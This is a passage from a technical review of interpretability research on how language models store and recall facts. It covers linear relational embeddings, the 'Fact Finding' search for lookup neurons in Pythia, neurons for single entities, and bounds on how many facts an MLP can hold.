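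Suppose "New York" has an average score of 6 across the reference landmarks and "Seattle" has an average of 4, and the second part adds 1.5 to "Seattle" for the Space Needle. With β = 1, "New York" scores higher, 6 to 5.5, but with β = 2.25, "Seattle" does, about 7.4 to 6.

Hernandez and colleagues used grid search to choose the layer for *s* for each relation. In GPT-J, the best choices ranged from the embeddings to layer 11. For athletes' sports, LREs worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. One explanation is that late layers discard the subject's attributes to make room for predicting the next word. Consistent with this, when the sport came directly after the athlete's name, with no words for the relation in between, the LRE kept improving in the later layers.

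### Faithfulness and causality

Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the LRE's top token matches the model's own. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model gets right, so a match in their tests is also a correct answer.

Causality measures whether the map can be run backwards to change an answer. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the experimenter takes *o*′, the model's output vector for Cat Stevens, and looks for the change in *s* that would produce it. If the map holds for both musicians, the difference between their outputs is *W* times the difference between their subject vectors, so

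$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

An exact derivation would also divide by β, but the larger, undivided edit works better. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction. After this edit, GPT-J wrote that Miles Davis plays the "guitar live with his band".

*W*† is a low-rank pseudoinverse, which inverts only the directions that *W* stretches most. Suppose *W* stretches one direction by 10 and another by 0.01. A full inverse would turn a real difference of 5 along the strong direction into a change of 0.5 in *s*, but an error of 0.1 along the weak direction into a change of 10. For GPT-J, the best rank was between 17 and 243, out of 4,096 dimensions.

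### Results on 47 relations

The dataset covers 47 relations and more than 10,000 subject-object pairs. Of the relations, 26 are factual, and the others concern common sense, grammar and word forms, or stereotypes. Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for 48% of the relations. The table gives a selection.

| Relation (GPT-J) | Distinct objects in the dataset | Faithfulness | Causality |
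|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and its past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Country and capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete and sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Star and constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Landmark and country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Company and headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person and mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| Company and CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

The worst results were for relations whose objects are names of people or companies. GPT-J names dozens of CEOs correctly, but no linear method the researchers tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. They suggest that the set of possible names is too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

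LREs beat several simpler methods, including adding a fixed vector to *s*, applying the output matrix directly to *s*, and fitting a linear regression to the same eight examples. An LRE that started from the subject's embedding did much worse than one that started from a later layer, as expected if the early layers enrich the subject. LREs worked about as well on vectors from prompts that contained only the subject, which suggests that they don't need the examples at the start of each prompt to indicate which attribute the model should prepare.

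Causality was usually higher than faithfulness, averaging 81% against 59% across GPT-J's relations. This is partly because the causality test takes *o*′ from the model's own run on the other subject, so the LRE doesn't have to predict it. The edits worked about as well as replacing *s* with the other subject's vector, which supports the claim that the map describes something the model uses. But each edit also adds a new direction to *s*, so the illusion described by Makelov, Lange and Nanda remains possible.

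### The attribute lens

An LRE can also be applied to the residual stream at any token and layer, and the output matrix can then turn the result into words. Hernandez and colleagues call this the attribute lens. It shows which object a vector favors for a chosen relation, rather than which next word it favors, as the logit lens does. On a prompt about Bill Bradley, a US senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton, the lens for one relation reads out his sport and the lens for another reads out his university.

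They used the lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J wrongly answer questions it would otherwise answer correctly. Some prompts stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. Others stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly. There were 11,891 prompts of each kind.

| How often the true answer ranked first | Repeated falsehood | Instruction to repeat |
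|---|---|---|
| GPT-J's own prediction | 2% | 3% |
| Attribute lens at the last mention of the subject | 54% | 63% |

The true answer was among the lens's top three in 71% and 78% of cases. In these prompts, the subject's vector often still carried the right attribute, so the error probably arose later, perhaps in attention heads that copy words from the prompt. The lens needs an LRE for the relation, and its accuracy is limited by that LRE's accuracy. For CEOs, it would usually show a wrong name even if the model could retrieve the right one.

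### Frequency in the training data

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether relations become linear when their facts appear often in the training text. They counted how often each fact's subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, searching about two trillion tokens of training data for the OLMo models. They then compared the average count for each of 24 factual relations with the causality of its LRE.

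In OLMo-7B, how often a relation's subject-object pairs co-occurred in the training data correlated with the LRE's average causality at 0.82. The correlation was weaker for subject counts alone (0.66) and object counts alone (0.59). Average causality was above 90% for relations whose pairs co-occurred at least about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held at every training checkpoint examined, so a relation with frequent facts could have a good LRE very early in training.

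Merullo and colleagues didn't retrain a model on altered data, and they say that their results don't support causal claims. Models also answer questions about frequent facts more accurately, and accuracy correlated with LRE causality at 0.74. But OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars with five examples in the prompt, while causality was only 44%. These stars and constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average, so the model seems to recall rare facts in a way that the LRE doesn't capture.

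Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link between co-occurrence and faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They used a different model, metric and set of relations, so this isn't a failed replication. They propose that a relation is linear when its answer is prominent in the subject's representation. To test this, they took Jacobians on the prompt "{} is known for", filled in with other subjects of the same type. They used the Jacobians to rank possible words for a subject without any information about the relation.

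LREs tended to be more faithful for relations where this method ranked the model's own answers higher. The correlation across 28 relations was 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. It can depend on small details, though. In Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when the researchers put a line break before the prompt. The attributes rate, which Geva and colleagues used to measure enrichment, had a near-zero or negative correlation with LRE faithfulness in all seven models.

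Some failures occur because the model misidentifies the subject. For the actor Barry Sobel, the method's top words in OLMo-3-7B included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better. For the star "rho01 Cnc", they included "machining" and "CNC", which suggest that the model confused the star with a machine tool. An LRE can't recover the star's constellation in that case.

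### What the matrix and the added vector contribute

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested whether *W* works without *b*, as in Paccanaro and Hinton's original design. In GPT-J, *W* alone matched the model's answers 90% of the time on 14 relations between word forms, such as noun and plural, compared with 95% for the full LRE. On other relations, *W* alone matched 40% of the time and the full LRE 61%.

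They found a similar contrast in Llama-7b when they averaged over four languages. On plurals, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full LRE scored 68%. On the colors of things, the matrix alone scored 19%, the full LRE scored 70%, and adding *b* to the subject's vector without any matrix scored 45%. One possible reason is that a plural is almost the same word as its singular, so most of the answer is already in the subject. Color words have less in common with the things they describe, and *b* can raise the scores of all color words.

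Rohweder and colleagues examined the LRE's two parts, the subject-dependent part and *b*, by swapping them between relations. They used 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B gives both correctly. The LRE for capitals gave the right answer for 12 of them. It still gave 12 capitals when the researchers kept *b* but replaced the subject-dependent part with the one from the largest-city relation. The reverse swap gave 8 largest cities, down from 12. On its own, *b* gave none.

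The *b* term seems to determine which kind of answer the LRE gives, and the matrix part determines which answer suits the subject. This resembles the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues, with *b* in the role of the relation heads. But the matrices aren't fully interchangeable, since the one from a prompt about currencies produced only 6 capitals. The experiment involved few subjects, and the researchers chose β partly by looking at some of the same subjects.

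### A formal condition for linear relations

The experiments so far measure how well an affine map predicts a model's answers. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, instead ask whether the vectors of related words satisfy a linear equation. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the vectors of two words. A relation *r* is linearly encoded if there are matrices *L* and *R* such that

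$$L e_1 + R e_2 = 0 \iff (t_1, t_2) \in r$$

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the words. If *L* is *W* and *R* is minus the identity matrix, the equation becomes *e*₂ = *We*₁, which is Paccanaro and Hinton's form.

Few relations satisfy this exactly, so Nedumpozhimana and colleagues look for the matrices that minimize the length of the left side for related pairs. They require its squared length to be at least 1 for unrelated pairs, because otherwise setting both matrices to zero would solve the problem. The approximation error is the average squared length for related pairs. They computed it for 40 relations in GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and in two models that, like BERT, read text in both directions.

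| Relations | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic, such as country and language | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Word meanings, such as part and whole | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The errors of zero are limited evidence that the matrices capture the relations, because a matrix can send any set of linearly independent vectors to any targets. GloVe vectors have 300 dimensions, and the relations for deriving one word from another had at most 202 pairs each, so even a random one-to-one pairing of the words could reach an error of zero. Testing the matrices on new pairs, or on shuffled ones, would show whether they capture the relation.

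The higher errors also have a partly mathematical cause. Suppose the related pairs include India with Hindi, India with English, and Britain with English. Then, for any vectors whatsoever,

$$(\text{Britain}, \text{Hindi}) = (\text{Britain}, \text{English}) + (\text{India}, \text{Hindi}) - (\text{India}, \text{English})$$

If the left side of the condition is zero for all three related pairs, it is also zero for Britain and Hindi, which are unrelated, so no model could satisfy the condition for such a relation. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues did find the highest errors for relations in which words have several partners. Xia and Kalita's result for word forms is better evidence of linearity in the model, because they tested each matrix on words they hadn't used to build it.

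### Relations with few possible answers

An LRE can score well while using little information about the subject. With β set to zero, it gives the same answer for every subject, but still matched GPT-J 17% of the time on average. In the extreme case of matching landmarks to continents, GPT-J's LRE had a faithfulness of 56%, but 74% of the answers in that dataset are "Antarctica", so always giving that answer might have done better.

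Rohweder and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.36) between faithfulness and the number of subjects that share each object. The effect was clearer after they accounted for how prominent the answers were. Relations with few possible answers, such as a landmark's continent or a name's gender, had more faithful LREs than the prominence of their answers predicted. Relations whose answers are almost all different, such as a person's father or mother or a company's CEO, had less faithful ones.

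Counting only the first token can make this worse. In OLMo-3-7B, the model's answer for where a person studied began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so an LRE could match that token without distinguishing one university from another. Faithfulness for presidents' birth years and election years was at first 100%, because the tokenizer puts a separate space before a number and both the model and the LRE predicted the space. After a correction, it fell to 74% and 79%.

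Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, propose a score to detect such trivial cases. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's probabilities over *k* possible answers for input *i*, and let *H* be the entropy of a distribution, scaled so that its maximum is 1. The score is

$$\mathrm{CSS} = 1 - H(\bar{p}) + \overline{H(p_i)}$$

where the bars denote averages over inputs. If the model always answers "yes" with certainty, both entropies are zero and the score is 1. If it is certain of "yes" for half the inputs and of "no" for the other half, the averaged distribution has an entropy of 1 and the score is 0. A high score warns that a constant answer would fit well. Reporting this score next to faithfulness would make it easier to compare relations.

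### Why a good fit doesn't locate a fact

The matrix *W*, which doesn't exist anywhere in the network, summarizes the combined effect of every layer after the one that supplies *s*, including MLP layers at the subject and attention heads that carry attributes to the last position. A good fit therefore describes the function these layers compute together, but not what each one contributes.

An LRE can provide evidence about when the model retrieves a fact. Suppose an LRE built from eight other landmarks takes the Space Needle's vector at layer 6 and returns "Seattle". A neuron in layer 10 that fires only for the Space Needle would not fire for any of the eight landmarks, so its derivatives would be close to zero and it would contribute almost nothing to *W*. The city was therefore probably already present in the vector at layer 6, in a form that the later layers treat much as they treat other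 cities. But either MLP layers or attention heads below layer 6 could have put it there.

A poor fit is also weak evidence about storage, because the model might retrieve a CEO's name in later layers, or the subject's vector might hold the name in a form that only a nonlinear step can read. Valer and colleagues also found that linearity doesn't depend on the model being right. They trained linear probes to reproduce a model's answer probabilities for questions about sentences. Llama-3.1-8B was bad at recognizing subjective statements, but its wrong answers were still approximately linear in its middle layers.

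*All or None* (2024) defines relational linearity mathematically and studies which linear properties all models with the same next-token probabilities share. According to Rohweder and colleagues, it shows that, under suitable conditions, relational linearity holds either in all of these models or in none. Relational linearity therefore couldn't be used to distinguish a model that kept a fact in its MLP weights from one that kept it in attention heads if both made identical predictions. The definition concerns final-layer representations, so the theorem doesn't directly cover an LRE that starts from a middle layer.

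## Looking for a lookup table in the neurons of a trained model

Many of the experiments so far suggest that early and middle MLP layers add a subject's attributes at the last token of its name. They don't show how the neurons in those layers map a name to an attribute. Perhaps the layers act as a lookup table, a mapping that gives each input its own output, with no rule or intermediate step that several entries share. A phone book is a lookup table because knowing one person's number doesn't help you work out anyone else's.

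A network could implement such a table with one neuron per entry. It could also use distributed storage, in which each fact depends on many neurons and each neuron serves many facts. The two ideas are compatible, since "lookup table" describes what the network computes and "distributed storage" describes how its weights do it. Suppose three neurons each add to a score that is positive for baseball and negative for basketball, measured relative to each neuron's average:

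| Athlete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Brett (baseball) | +2 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Babe Ruth (baseball) | −1 | +2 | +2 | +3 |
| Michael Jordan (basketball) | +1 | −4 | +1 | −2 |
| Tim Duncan (basketball) | −2 | +1 | −2 | −3 |

Each neuron alone gives the wrong sport for at least one athlete, but the totals are all correct. Fixing neuron 2 at its average changes only Jordan's answer, so an experimenter might conclude that it stores Jordan's sport, although it contributes to every total. Fixing neuron 3 at its average changes no answers.

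### From a full model to five MLP layers

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of five posts from Google DeepMind, describes an attempt to work out how real neurons perform such a lookup. The researchers studied how Pythia-2.8b recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. It was the smallest model that could do this for many athletes. Each prompt first stated that Tiger Woods plays golf, an example that favored none of the three answers, and then asked about another athlete. The researchers kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

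They chose names because a single token usually isn't enough to identify a person. "Adam" appears in both Adam Smith and Adam Driver, so the model has to combine the tokens. Adding up evidence from each token doesn't work either. If the basketball score *s* were a term for the first name plus a term for the surname, then

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

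A linear function of the two tokens that gives high scores to both real players, Michael Jordan and Keith Smith, would also give a high score to Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. A nonlinear function avoids this. If *m* is 1 when the first name is Michael and *j* is 1 when the surname is Jordan, and each is 0 otherwise, a neuron that computes ReLU(*m* + *j* − 1) acts as a logical AND, with output 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan.

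Before looking at neurons, the Google DeepMind team removed as much of the model as it could. Patching showed that a few attention heads write the sport at the end of the prompt, and that the most important, head 20 in layer 16, mostly reads from the last token of the name. (Layer numbers here start at 0, and the model has 32 layers.) The team multiplied this head's matrix by the output vectors of the three sports:

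$$\text{scores} = (x - \bar{x})\,W_{OV}^{16,20}\,U_{\text{sports}}$$

Here *x* is the residual stream at the last name token and *x̄* is its average. The formula is linear, so it can only read out a sport that is already present as a direction in the stream. It is built from the model's own weights, so it can't overfit to a set of athletes as a trained classifier could.

| What remains of the model | Correct sports |
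|---|---|
| Everything | 100%, because of how the team chose the athletes |
| Everything below layer 16, then the linear read-out | 98% |
| Only the name as input, no attention from layer 2 on, read-out after layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, with the read-out after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, without MLP layer 1 | 81% |

The name alone is nearly enough to recover an athlete's sport, which fits the account of subject enrichment. Attention in layers 0 and 1 is essential because it brings information from the earlier name tokens to the last one. For two-token names, the team could fix those attention weights at their averages, so the input to layer 2 became the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turned this sum into a representation from which the linear read-out recovered the sport for about 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

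The search had narrowed to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. But these layers alone fail for about one athlete in seven, so other parts of the model must matter for some names. The team thinks later MLP layers mostly strengthen the signal.

### Single-step detokenization

Detokenization means combining raw tokens into a representation of what they jointly refer to. The Google DeepMind team first considered a simple version, in which each neuron computes an AND on the tokens of an athlete's name and directly writes every known fact about the athlete. Each neuron would fire for many athletes, and each athlete would activate a different set of neurons. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also fire for Tim Jordan, but such errors would mostly cancel out across the set.

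If this were right, the five layers would work in parallel, without needing one another's output. The team tested this by replacing what one MLP layer passed directly to another with its average over athletes. Performance dropped substantially, especially when the replaced signal came from layer 2. This is weaker evidence against parallel lookup than it seems, because layer 2 might transform every name in the same way, for example by doubling the surname's vector. Later layers could come to rely on that change even if layer 2 looked nothing up.

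Under the hypothesis, the same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person, since recognizing the name is the same task each time. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could produce, set each neuron in the five layers to its average activation, one at a time, and measured the effect on each fact. The effects on different facts were barely correlated, except for those on his draft year and an Olympic year. The test covered only one athlete, and other neurons might compensate for a missing one, which would make the individual effects hard to interpret.

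The most direct test asked whether the neurons that write the sport compute the AND themselves. The team measured how much more a neuron responds to a full name than its separate tokens would predict:

$$E(A, B) - E(\text{not } A, B) - E(A, \text{not } B) + E(\text{not } A, \text{not } B)$$

A neuron's non-linear excess is *E*[*A*, *B*] − *E*[*A*, not *B*] − *E*[not *A*, *B*] + *E*[not *A*, not *B*], where *A* means that the first name is Michael, *B* that the surname is Jordan, and *E* is the average activation over names of each kind. The excess is zero for a neuron that only adds up the tokens. Consider the neuron ReLU(*m* + *j* − 1), where *m* is 1 for the first name Michael, *j* is 1 for the surname Jordan, and both are otherwise 0. For the four kinds of name, in the order above, its input is 1, 0, 0 and −1, an excess of 0, and its output is 1, 0, 0 and 0, an excess of 1, so the neuron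 computes the AND. A neuron that reads an existing "Michael Jordan" direction already has an excess of 1 in its input and adds nothing.

Across athletes, the excess that neurons created themselves and passed directly to head 20 made up a median of about 23% of the total. Many of the neurons that write the sport must therefore read the outputs of earlier neurons. The calculation required several subjective choices about which neurons to count, and the team warns against relying on it too heavily. But single-step detokenization failed all three tests, so it is probably wrong, at least in its simple form.

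### Hash and lookup

The failure suggested a mechanism with two stages. The first MLP layers would act as a hash function, scrambling the sum of name tokens into a new vector that is nearly perpendicular to the vector for any other name. Later layers would then map the scrambled vectors to sports. Scrambling would remove the misleading similarity between Michael Jordan and Michael Smith, so a single neuron could respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to a swapped name such as Tim Jordan.

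Pure hashing wouldn't depend on which names the model had learned, and this led to several predictions that the Google DeepMind team could test.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A linear classifier can't find the sport until the lookup layers | Accuracy started at about 50% for the summed tokens, where guessing gives 33%, and rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5 |
| Early layers treat known and unknown names alike | Known names produced larger MLP outputs, even in layer 1 |
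| MLP layers break the additive structure of names | MLP outputs were 60% to 70% of the way to losing it completely, compared with 20% to 40% for layers with shuffled weights |

To measure additive structure, the team averaged an MLP layer's outputs for two athletes' names, then swapped the surnames and averaged again. If the layer is linear, the two averages are equal. The gap between real and shuffled layers suggests that training made the layers especially good at separating names, but it doesn't show that this is their main function. The residual stream after layer 6 still had about half of its additive structure.

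The smooth rise in accuracy rules out a clean division into hashing layers and lookup layers. A looser version could still be true, in which early layers mostly scramble names but also add some information about the sport. The team thinks there may be some truth to this but found it extremely hard to falsify, because almost any result fits if the early layers can do some lookup and the later layers some hashing.

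### A neuron for baseball

Some of the computation showed up in single neurons. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 fires more strongly for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Fixing its activation at its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Its effect on the answer runs through head 20, so it fits the idea of a lookup neuron.

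The neuron could be recognizing players or amplifying a baseball signal from earlier layers. Its input weights partly point along the baseball direction, which suggests amplification. But when the researchers removed the baseball-related directions from its input, the figure fell only to 83%, so the neuron does more than amplify those directions.

A stricter test also couldn't separate recognition from amplification. The researchers removed from each athlete's vector everything in the space spanned by the roughly 1,500 others, and the neuron still ranked baseball players higher about 60% of the time. The neuron could have been using information specific to each player. But if every player's vector is a shared baseball direction plus a lot of random noise, 1,500 noisy examples don't capture that direction exactly, so some of it survives the removal and could produce the same result.

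The neuron does not represent only baseball, since in Wikipedia text it also fired on "External" in the heading "External Links" and on part of the word "goalkeeping".

### Why a lookup may have nothing to read

After six to seven months of full-time work, Nanda and colleagues gave up on a complete explanation. They suspect that the task itself is part of the reason. The Google DeepMind team makes the argument by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A macrofeature is a property that many inputs share, such as having the first name George. A microfeature picks out one input or a few closely related ones, such as being Michael Jordan. The argument then has four steps:

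1. In a pure memorization task, having seen other examples doesn't help with a new one, beyond showing how common each answer is.
2. A macrofeature that was available from the input and helped predict the answer would help with new examples, so a pure memorization task has none.
3. The intermediate states of a network that solves the task can therefore contain only irrelevant macrofeatures or arbitrary combinations of microfeatures.
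4. Interpretability research usually explains a network as a series of steps between meaningful intermediate states, so for this task the only such explanation is to write out the whole table.

In a model that recalls which sport an athlete plays, one neuron's activation might be 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and so on for the other athletes. The full list of activations is the shortest exact description of that neuron. The neurons' outputs are added together, and training has adjusted them so that the total for each athlete favors the right sport. By contrast, the activations of an image classifier neuron that responds to vertical edges can be summarized as "detects vertical edges".

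The argument is convincing about macrofeatures, but it goes too far in concluding that intermediate states are unreadable. A network with one neuron per athlete would solve a pure memorization task, and "is Michael Jordan" is a readable intermediate state. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it too inefficient for a model that has to store many facts. Their conclusion about readability therefore depends on an assumption about efficiency, not on the definition of memorization.

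Facts about people also aren't independent. An athlete who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball, so a model could save space by storing the team and inferring the sport from it. The researchers call tasks with partial regularities "memorization with rules of thumb" and expect some meaningful intermediate states in them. The sports task is partly of this kind, since name tokens alone gave 50% accuracy. The network might also be organized in a way that doesn't involve meaningful states. For instance, each neuron's output could be a weak, independent predictor of the sport, and the sum of many could be reliable, much as in the table of four athletes.

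The team also trained small MLPs to assign random labels to pairs of integers, which left no pattern to learn, and found them no easier to interpret than Pythia. It left most of these experiments out of the posts because the results were all negative. This is evidence that small networks trained with gradient descent don't naturally find a readable solution. It may not apply to language models, though, because each pair of integers had only one label. A person in a language model has dozens of attributes, so the model can benefit from computing the person's identity once and reusing it.

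### Early MLPs as multi-token embeddings

Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLP layers as a black box that turns a name into a "multi-token embedding". The embedding of a single token is a stored row in a table, so researchers don't ask how a model computes it. They would treat the early layers as a similar table for names like "Michael Jordan", and focus on which directions in the resulting vector represent which attributes and how later layers use them.

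One drawback is that researchers then can't be sure they have found every fact the layers add. Someone who knows the directions for sport and team could miss one for, say, a criminal record. Researchers could get some idea of how much is missing by replacing the layers' output with the known attributes and measuring how much worse the model predicts ordinary text.

The analogy with an embedding table also requires that early layers depend mainly on nearby tokens. The Google DeepMind team tested this by cutting off earlier text and comparing a token's residual stream with and without it. With five tokens of context, the two were most similar in the early layers, though not identical, and the similarity fell gradually between layers 0 and 10. Punctuation and common words depended more on distant text than word fragments did. For names, then, a fixed table is a good approximation, but early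 layers also do some other work.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee et al., 2024) supports a similar division with a different kind of experiment, deleting layers or swapping neighboring ones. Models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions, and changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. The paper proposes that models go through four stages, the first of which is detokenization. The damage shows that early layers are hard to replace, but not that they look up facts.

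### Three sports and fifty thousand neurons

The choice of task limits what the failure proves. Each athlete has three possible answers, which is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the whole dataset of 1,500 facts contains at most about 2,400 bits. The five layers have around 50,000 neurons, each with thousands of weights, and those neurons also serve everything else the model does with a recent word. Nanda and colleagues point out this mismatch. Many mechanisms could fit so few facts, and a neuron that looks arbitrary on athletes might have a clear function on a wider range of text.

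Selecting athletes by the model's answers can also include lucky guesses. If the model knew nothing about 1,000 athletes and confidently guessed one of the three sports for each, about 333 would be counted as known. The Google DeepMind team set the 50% threshold partly to reduce the number of lucky guesses. A guess based on the sound of a name would still count as recall, a problem Saynova and colleagues found in CounterFact. Relations with hundreds of possible answers, such as birthplace or employer, would reduce both problems, but would make it harder to build the kind of linear read-out the team used to isolate the five layers.

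### Editing the lookup layers without reading them

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing where the lookup happens is useful even if nobody can explain how it works. They trained classifiers to predict athletes' sports from the activations of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and treated the layers where accuracy rose quickly as the lookup layers. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to change which sport the model associated with 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same number of parameters chosen by causal tracing or at random.

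Edits to the lookup layers held up best when the researchers changed the questions to multiple choice, and when they retrained the model on the true sports of half the edited athletes to see whether it recovered the true sports of the other half. Edits to components chosen by causal tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. These results agree with Hase and colleagues' doubts about tracing, but they suggest that choosing layers a different way can help.

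Nanda cautioned in the discussion of *Fact Finding* that edits of this kind might cancel a fact without removing it. Guo and colleagues partly address this, because their classifiers found the new sport in the model's intermediate activations after the edit. Retraining also recovered few of the original facts, as one would expect if the edit had damaged the stored associations.

### Neurons for single entities

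Later work has found more readable neurons than *Fact Finding* would lead one to expect. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or organization whatever the question. The title refers to the old idea in neuroscience that one brain cell might respond only to one's grandmother. They ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and scored every neuron at the last token of the name:

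$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

Here *z* is the neuron's activation relative to its usual level on unrelated text. A neuron with a mean of 10 scores 50 if its standard deviation is 2, but only 10 if its standard deviation is 10. For 99% of 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 of 28. For Barack Obama, most misspellings and variants of his name led to the same neuron.

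To test whether the neurons matter, Yona and colleagues multiplied their activations by negative numbers. With a multiplier of −3, a measure of the model's recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly specific effect. This test is harsher than removing a neuron because it makes the neuron write the reverse of its usual output. If ten neurons each added 1 to an answer's score, removing one would leave 9, but multiplying its activation by −3 would leave 6.

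Their injection test is more impressive. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of many entities, and switched on one entity's neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, and counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions. The model answered 63.3% correctly with the right neuron switched on, compared with 1.8% with another entity's neuron or with none. They chose the neuron's activation strength separately for each entity, which they say may make the results look better than a fixed strength would.

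An Obama neuron is the kind of readable microfeature that a memorizing network could use. If every famous name works the same way, the result conflicts with the finding that different neurons matter for different facts about Michael Jordan. But the two studies examined different models, and Yona and colleagues specifically searched for neurons that respond to every question about an entity. The causal evidence was weaker in the other six models they tested. Their entities were also very well known, and a model might represent a president with one neuron but a minor-league pitcher with hundreds.

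Finding the neuron that recognizes Obama also doesn't show where his attributes come from. Its value vector could contain several of them as separate directions, or only his identity, which later layers would use to look up his wife or birthplace. To help distinguish these possibilities, one could switch on only that neuron and test which attributes a linear read-out can find immediately after its layer.

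*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) splits a model's weight matrices into rank-one pieces, only a few of which are active on any input, and studies these instead of neurons. In GPT-2 small, it found two pieces in the first MLP layer that respond to "obe" and "Bryant" in Kobe Bryant's name, and one that responds to "Woods" in Tiger Woods's. Suppressing them made the model much less likely to name the right sport. Because each piece responds to a single token, the result suggests that the model doesn't need to detect a combination of tokens (an AND) to recognize a distinctive name. But these two examples don't show how it handles names like Michael Jordan's, where each token is common.

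Researchers may also be able to find memorized content without decoding it. Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* starts from the observation that changing a weight direction used for one memorized passage affects the loss on very few examples, while changing one that supports general skills affects the loss on many. The loss averaged over a large dataset therefore curves little along the directions that hold memorized content, and Goodfire uses this to suppress them. The method separates rarely used weights from widely used ones but doesn't show which fact a given direction holds.

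Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, describe most of this research as forensic, because it starts from a trained model and tries to work out where the facts are stored. They instead construct MLPs that store a chosen set of facts, so they know from the start what the weights should contain.

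## How many facts an MLP can hold, and in what form

Anyone who builds an MLP for a chosen set of facts, as Dugan and colleagues do, must first decide how big to make it. Counting gives a lower limit. Suppose a model must answer questions about *F* subjects, and each answer is one of *M* possibilities. If the facts follow no pattern, the model may have to hold any of *M* to the power *F* different sets of answers. Weights that take up *B* bits have at most 2 to the power *B* different settings, and each setting produces one set of answers. The weights can cover every case only if

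$$2^B \ge M^F, \qquad\text{so}\qquad B \ge F\log_2 M$$

Storing a million facts with a thousand possible answers each takes about 10 million bits, because log₂ 1,000 is just under 10. If each of *F* facts has its own answer, storing them takes *F* log₂ *F* bits, or about 20 million for a million facts. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow in proportion to the number of bits. At 2 bits per weight, storing 10 million bits takes 5 million weights.

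GPT-J is too small to give each of a million facts its own neuron. A neuron's key and value vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so a million neurons would need about 8.2 billion weights, and the whole model has only 6 billion parameters. Its MLP layers contain about 460,000 neurons, so it could still give some facts their own neurons.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a model too small to store every fact can do no better on average than to store the most frequently needed ones and guess the rest. With 5 million bits, a model could hold half of the million facts. If that half covers 95% of the questions, the model's loss is at least 5% of the loss from pure guessing.

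The limit is strict only for arbitrary facts. If an athlete's team determines their sport, storing the sport takes no extra bits. The argument also doesn't show whether the bits are stored in MLP layers, attention or embeddings.

### Measured capacity

In a later part of their series (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how close trained models come to this limit. They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. Each person's attributes, excluding the name, contain 47.6 bits of information. They calculated how much a model had learned from its loss on only the words that state facts. For example, a birth city is one of 200, which is 7.6 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, so it is counted as having learned 6.6 bits.

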